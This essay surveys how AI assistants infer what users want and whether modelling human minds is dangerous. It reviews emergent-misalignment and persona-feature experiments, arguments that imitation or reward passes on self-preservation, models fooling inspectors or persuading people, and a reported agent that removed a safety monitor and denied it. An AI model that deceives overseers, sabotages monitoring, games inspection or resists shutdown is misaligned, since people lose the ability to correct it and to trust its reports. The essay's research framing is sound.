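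Anthropic published its current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, list several things that Claude should consider when somebody asks for help:

- **Immediate desires.** A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from.
- **Final goals.** Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them.
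- **Background standards.** The user probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language, even if she would never think to mention it.
- **Autonomy.** If she wants the bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should do it her way.
- **Wellbeing.** Claude should give weight to her long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest.

They also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But they count unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a fault.

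The two documents therefore agree on most cases and differ more in what they put first. OpenAI starts from the user's intent and has the model raise considerations she might endorse on reflection. Anthropic makes her wellbeing a separate consideration, which gives Claude more reason to look beyond her words and makes the warning against paternalism more important. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. He complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

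A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when each response makes sense. Suppose that wrongly overriding a user's words does 3 units of harm, taking her too literally usually does 1, and asking her does 0.1. Overriding does more harm because it also takes a decision away from her. Taking her literally does 20 units of harm if it would destroy something irreplaceable.

| Request | Chance that she wants something other than the literal request | Expected cost of following the words | Expected cost of acting on the inferred wish | Cost of asking |
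|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A word that means happy" | 98% | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Send an angry email | 60% | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Fix a bug in an unusual way | 5% | 0.05 | 2.85 | 0.10 |
| Delete old photos that may have no backup | 5% | 1.00 | 2.85 | 0.10 |

The assistant should offer several words, ask about the email, fix the bug as requested, and ask about the photos. The user is equally likely to mean the bug and photo requests literally, but a mistake about the photos would be permanent. Offering several words is hardly paternalistic, because the user can still pick one.

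The calculation depends on how accurately the assistant estimates its chance of having read someone correctly. If it estimates 98% when the true figure is 80%, the average loss from acting on the inferred wish is 0.60, not 0.06. An overconfident assistant will therefore be paternalistic even if its designers have weighed the harms correctly. Published principles don't guarantee good judgment either. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

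Constructed preferences strengthen the case for asking. If a user hasn't yet decided whether she wants to send the email, even a perfect model of her mind contains no decision for the assistant to discover, and she will decide by answering. But the assistant's wording may influence her answer, just as Lichtenstein and Slovic found different preferences when they asked people to choose between options than when they asked for prices. A mistaken reminder of what she wanted last week could also influence her, since people in the choice-blindness experiments came to prefer faces they had originally rejected after being led to believe they had chosen them. For an important decision, the assistant could put the question in more than one way and tell her if her answers conflict.

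## Is it dangerous for an AI to model human minds?

One danger of AI systems that model people is manipulation. An assistant that knows how its wording will affect a user's answer can use that knowledge to help her decide, or to steer her towards whatever suits somebody else. Another danger is that a system that represents human motives might come to act on them. Either danger can exist without the other, since a system could manipulate people expertly for its owner without having picked up any human drive. A system that had picked up a drive to preserve itself might also be bad at predicting how people respond, and so bad at manipulating them.

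### Does imitating people pass on their motives?

Bengio and colleagues argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that training an AI to imitate human writing can be dangerous. People who write have goals, so a system that learns to continue their text learns to imitate agents. From the opening of a text, the model may infer what sort of person is writing and what goal that person would have, then produce words that serve that goal, even if the text never mentions it. Staying alive and gaining power help with almost any human project, so a model is likely to learn these goals too. This hardly matters if the model only writes stories, but if its words are commands to a computer, imitating someone who is protecting himself could lead it to protect itself. Russell has made a similar argument in lectures.

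Developers try to set up contexts that bring out a benevolent character, but they can't anticipate every context, so they can't anticipate every character the model might adopt. Imitating humans also wouldn't keep a system's abilities at a human level, because the system learns from nearly everyone who has written anything, can search faster than a person, and can run as many copies of itself that share what they find.

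The same paper describes another route to self-preservation, which doesn't depend on imitation and would apply even to a system that had never been trained on human text. After pre-training, developers reward models for succeeding at tasks, and a model can't succeed if it is switched off. The paper compares a system trained this way to a bear cub whose trainers reward it with fish. Once the cub is a full-grown grizzly, it can take the fish. A capable enough AI might likewise seize control of the computer that records its rewards, and then stop anyone from taking that control away.

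So when an assistant resists shutdown in a test, researchers can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it learned to do so from people or from rewards. Only the first explanation gives a reason to worry about modelling human minds.

### The actress and the drunks

One reply is that learning to predict people doesn't make an AI like them. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an excellent actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a particular bar without becoming drunk herself. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, because if she were drunk she might confuse one drunk with another.

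People sometimes predict what an angry friend will do by letting themselves feel a little angry. Yudkowsky and Soares think this works because human brains are built alike, whereas a language model starts out nothing like the people it has to predict. They are discussing a system trained only for prediction, and they note that developers now train models for other things too. They don't find the argument reassuring, because a model that can produce angry words without anger can also produce kind words without kindness, and they expect whatever produces the words to be not very human at all.

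Drunkenness is a convenient example because it makes a predictor worse, while ambition might not. An ambitious actress could still tell Alice from Carol, so training wouldn't necessarily remove her ambition. But there is no obvious reason why training would create ambition, so the analogy does put the burden of proof on those who think that predicting ambitious people makes a predictor ambitious.

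The comparison to an actress is less reassuring about what the system does. The actress stops acting when the play ends, but an AI agent may spend all its time acting out its predictions with real tools. If she had to drive a car exactly as Alice would after six drinks, being sober would not make her passengers any safer.

### Would a good imitator be safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an AI that imitates people would be unlikely to cause human extinction, because it would do what people do. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

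Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite view, most of which involve some component inside the imitator taking over. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, is that a good predictor needs a component that decides what to think about. That component's goal is accurate prediction, which, like almost any goal, is easier to achieve with control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component would first have to believe that its choices affect the world. So far, they have only affected a calculation that ends when the prediction appears. The hypothesis that its choices affect only this calculation fits everything the component has observed, and is simpler than the hypothesis that it is running on a computer on Earth.

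Another argument is that a system that can simulate people planning must contain machinery for planning, and that this machinery would produce plans to gain power because power is useful. Cohen and Hutter point out that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. If the machinery calculates which emails would get a computer factory built, nothing happens unless something sends them. But in an AI agent, ordinary software may well send them. Safety then depends on the plans being the rather lazy, limited ones that people make.

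They also consider a hidden agent that imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. During training, its only useful job would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating, and approving takes no intelligence. They therefore expect training to gradually remove the agent or repurpose its part of the network, though they concede that this argument isn't conclusive.

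In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a reader who agreed with its conclusion disputed the main argument. He argued that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do with the ability. He expected that at least 10% of people would take $10 trillion without others' consent if they could keep and spend it. He thought imitators are probably safe because they would be weak, not because they would have human motives. Another participant replied that most people lose interest in taking risks for more wealth once they have enough, and that a good imitator would too.

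The reader is right about the first half of the argument. The second half still holds, because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, but it applies only to extinction. People commit fraud and blackmail quite often, so a perfect imitator would sometimes commit them too, possibly in thousands of copies at once.

Cohen and Hutter consider imitators far less dangerous than systems that developers reward for competence at long-term plans, and they want regulators to treat the two differently. Their reassurance about imitators therefore applies more to a pre-trained predictor than to a finished assistant, which developers have also trained by reward.

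### Bad code and bad character

Experiments since 2025 show that training such a predictor further on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw, with no comment or explanation. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman.

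On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original model's. On a broader set of 48 questions, GPT-4o's rate was only 6%. The newer GPT-4.1 had a rate of about 50% on the eight questions. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the users' requests to ask for it, for reasons such as teaching. The model then learned to write the code without becoming broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intention behind the code matters, not just its content.

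Marks and colleagues explain this as an inference about character. On their account, training on an example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. The table shows how such an inference could work, using invented numbers. A helpful and competent assistant inserts a flaw that nobody asked for 1% of the time, and a careless or malicious one does so 50% of the time. If the user asks for a flaw, all three are equally likely to supply it.

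| Character | Before training | After three flaws nobody asked for | After three flaws the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and competent | 98% | 0.04% | 98% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 75% | 1.5% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 25% | 0.5% |

The calculation explains why the request makes such a difference, but not why the network would favour malice over carelessness. Carelessness explains the flaws equally well and is surely more common among real programmers, but it wouldn't lead the network to recommend hitmen. Either the network's initial estimate of malice must be unusually high, or something else must lead it to favour malice.

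Betley and colleagues found the effect even when they trained a purely pre-trained Alibaba model on insecure code. The resulting model answered everything with code, so they had to embed their test questions in the code of a web application. Post-training is therefore not necessary for the effect, although a predictor that hasn't been trained on insecure code doesn't show it.

### The persona behind the change

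If a network infers a character, researchers should be able to find that character inside it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 that had become more active after the harmful training, strengthened each one in the original model, and kept the ten that most affected its behavior.

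The most powerful of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary training text. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, such as deliberately terrible joke advice. This helps explain why the misaligned versions didn't just act like a careless programmer. Text contains many characters who give bad advice on purpose, and they may fit thousands of consistently bad answers better than someone who makes occasional mistakes.

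The OpenAI team also produced the effect with reward alone. They gave a reasoning model, o3-mini, higher scores for wrong answers, without showing it any wrong answers to copy. It became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". Because a single score carries very little information, the team suspects that the training activated something the network had already learned. Reward training brought out a character that probably came from imitation, so it is hard to attribute the result to just one of them.

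In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked where such features come from. They tested four openly available models and found that strengthening a single feature could cause up to 62% of an aligned model's answers to be misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the view that the motives come from human writing. But people who write about villains usually don't share their aims, so the network may have learned something closer to how stories portray wickedness than to the writers' own motives.

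In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the representation exists before the harmful training. He had a 14-billion-parameter model process the same response twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in the network's activity had to come from how it represented the speaker. This difference was similar across four unrelated topics.

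Removing this pattern throughout the harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding it to the original model, without any harmful training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked learning altogether instead of stopping the behaviour from spreading. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found between insecure and educational code also didn't appear in this model's answers. If anything, the educational version did slightly worse. Nadaf studied just one model, and it had already been through assistant training, so his results don't show that the pattern came from pre-training.

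Some explanations don't involve inferring a character. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that networks learn the broad change because it is easier for the training algorithm to find than the narrow one. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model produced sequences of numbers, and researchers removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. No human reader could infer malice from the remaining numbers, so at least some traits spread without anything like ordinary reasoning about why somebody wrote something.

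### Represented or adopted?

A network represents a motive if some pattern in its activity tracks that motive in the people or characters in the text it processes. It has adopted the motive, in a practical sense, if the same pattern also guides what the assistant does across unrelated tasks. The toxic persona feature meets both conditions after the harmful training, since it responds to villains in text and also guides the assistant's own answers. Before that training, GPT-4o already contained the feature but gave no misaligned answers on the test questions.

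The actress analogy therefore fits GPT-4o before the harmful training, when it could represent villains without behaving like one. It fits less well afterward. A network learns to represent many characters by predicting text, and training on a few thousand examples can make a bad one its default.

In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model represented a motive that it probably hadn't adopted. They wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which mentioned being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was to make paperclips, the standard aim of a runaway AI in thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training encouraged this goal, and think the model drew on stories about AI. The model then gave the user an ordinary answer about how AI assistants differ, and nothing in the example suggests that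 it would ever have pursued the goal.

"Adopted" is also a strong word for the misaligned models, whose behaviour Betley and colleagues describe as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that praises dictators in one conversation and gives dangerous medical advice in the next has taken on a nasty character, but it isn't working towards anything. The argument that imitation passes on self-preservation requires a persistent drive that leads to plans, and these experiments don't demonstrate one. Wang and colleagues came a little closer, but again through reward training, by rewarding models for cheating on real coding tasks. These models showed no broad misalignment on the usual questions, but they deceived people more and were more inclined to sabotage oversight.

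Researchers also haven't settled whether a language model has purposes beyond those of the characters it plays. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views. In one, the network is like an alien that has its own purposes and wears the assistant as a mask. In the other, it is like an operating system that runs the assistant as a program and has no purposes of its own. They don't know which is closer to the truth. Strengthening or weakening a persona won't settle the question, because a network with its own purposes could also switch personas.

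Retraining a misaligned model on good data can hide the damage without removing it. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o almost completely with 120 examples of secure code. But *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models given similar repairs passed general tests and still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original harmful training. Catching the problem earlier may work better. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model's answers still seemed fine. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control a model's character traits, and researchers have proposed using them to flag suspicious data before training begins.

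### The case for systems that know nothing about people

An AI with no motives of its own could still use its knowledge of people against them, or make their approval worthless as a safety check. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant gave the main argument for avoiding such knowledge in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine asking a powerful AI to design a city's transport network, and they ask how much it proves if the design looks good to inspectors.

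Suppose 80% of a system's train designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. If the system models trains but not inspectors, its bad designs have ordinary, visible faults, and inspectors approve only 10% of them. An approved design is then good with probability 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or 97%. Now suppose the system has also learned what inspectors like, and inspectors approve 90% of its bad designs too. The probability that an approved design is good falls to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 80%, the same as before inspection.

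Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who learns from past exam papers instead of studying the subject. They acknowledge that the problem remains even without a model of people. If developers keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system until they see no faults, they will gradually select for faults they can't see. But Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a system that models its inspectors directly.

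Their other main concern is mistakes in building the system. A system that understands people could easily become one that manipulates them, because it could use the same knowledge to predict what they will overlook and how they will react. A detailed record of human preferences could also be dangerous if a programmer made a sign error that reversed the system's goal. A puzzle-solving program with that error would be bad at puzzles, but a program that had learned exactly what people want would pursue exactly what they want to avoid. They add that detailed enough simulations of people might be able to suffer.

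"Thoughts on Human Models" acknowledges that building AI without models of people is difficult too. A system that has never learned anything about people is hard to put to good use, because somebody has to specify every task completely instead of relying on the system to work out what they mean. It is also hard to keep out all information about people, since even puzzles contain some about whoever set them. The paper describes its arguments as not decisive and mainly calls for more research on avoiding human models, which it considers a neglected approach.

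*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation in which Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed the idea with Garrabrant. Shah agreed that knowledge of people brings a system closer to manipulating them. But he thought that human oversight of how a system reasons could greatly increase safety, and that a system can't learn to satisfy human overseers without learning something about them. He added that many useful tasks also require such knowledge. He thought the task mattered more than the training method. He would push AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, and he pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of science that needs no model of people.

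Garrabrant and Shah disagreed mainly about how well people can inspect an AI's reasoning. Garrabrant thought researchers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. Shah was much more optimistic. The experiments on personas give his view some support, since researchers found a feature that distinguishes a malicious assistant from a normal one. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and the models were not hiding it.

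The most capable general AI systems already infer things about the people behind their training text, so only specialised systems like AlphaFold can now realistically avoid modelling humans altogether.

### Reading people and persuading them

Researchers can measure some of what a system can do with its knowledge of people. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal details, including age, income, location and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95% of the time. It could use clues that the writer probably didn't think of as personal. For example, a complaint about a "hook turn" suggests Melbourne, where drivers make one at certain junctions.

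The researchers estimated that this cost about a hundredth as much as paying people to do it. But the answers used to score GPT-4 came mostly from human readers who had judged each detail fairly certain. The score therefore shows that GPT-4 could match careful readers when people had clearly revealed such details, and it may be lower for people who reveal less.

Knowing someone's age and income is also very different from knowing their fears and desires. The best evidence on whether models can know these is indirect. If a model can use what it knows about someone, messages tailored to that person should persuade them more than generic ones.

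In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues tested whether personal information makes a debater more persuasive. They had 900 Americans each debate a topic online with another person or with GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without them, it did not reliably beat people. Human debaters gained no clear advantage from the same information.

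Larger studies have found much smaller effects from personalisation. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts showed political messages written by GPT-4 to more than 8,500 people. The messages changed opinions, but those tailored to the reader were no more persuasive on average than the rest. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and a larger team had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and giving it the right instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

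These results count against the fear that an AI with a short profile of someone can say exactly the right words to change her mind. They suggest that knowing what persuades people in general is more useful than knowing details about the individual. That general knowledge is still a kind of human model, and Kumar and Garrabrant would expect the loss of accuracy from a system that aims for approval instead of truth. The studies used a few demographic details and single conversations about politics. None tested an assistant that had spent a year learning what a particular user is ashamed of, where tailoring would be most likely to work.

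### Does explicit modelling make things better or worse?

Explicitly modelling people's motives probably lowers the risk that an AI will acquire those motives itself. The experiments on personas suggest that a language model uses some of the same internal patterns to represent a villain and to behave like one, and that this is why a little training can move it from the first to the second. A system like Scientist AI would separate representation from behaviour, because it would treat a motive as a hypothesis about somebody and not as a role to play. But if an ordinary language model proposes the hypotheses, the system also inherits that model's characters. And if developers connect the inferred goals to a planner so that the system can help people achieve them, a mistake in the connection could make it pursue the wrong goals. Nobody has yet tested whether an explicit system resists emergent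 misalignment better than an implicit one.

An explicit model of a user makes deliberate misuse easier, because a written list of the user's weaknesses is simple to search, sell or steal. Someone who wants the same information from a neural network has to know how to ask for it. But the list also makes it easier to catch a system that manipulates people without its owner's knowledge, because an auditor can read the system's inferences and check when it used them. The user can also ask the company to delete an entry.

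Explicit modelling also partly addresses the problem of the transport inspectors. If the model of people is a separate component, developers can let the system consult it about what passengers need but withhold everything about what inspectors approve. They can't easily do that with a language model, because its training data already includes many inspection reports.
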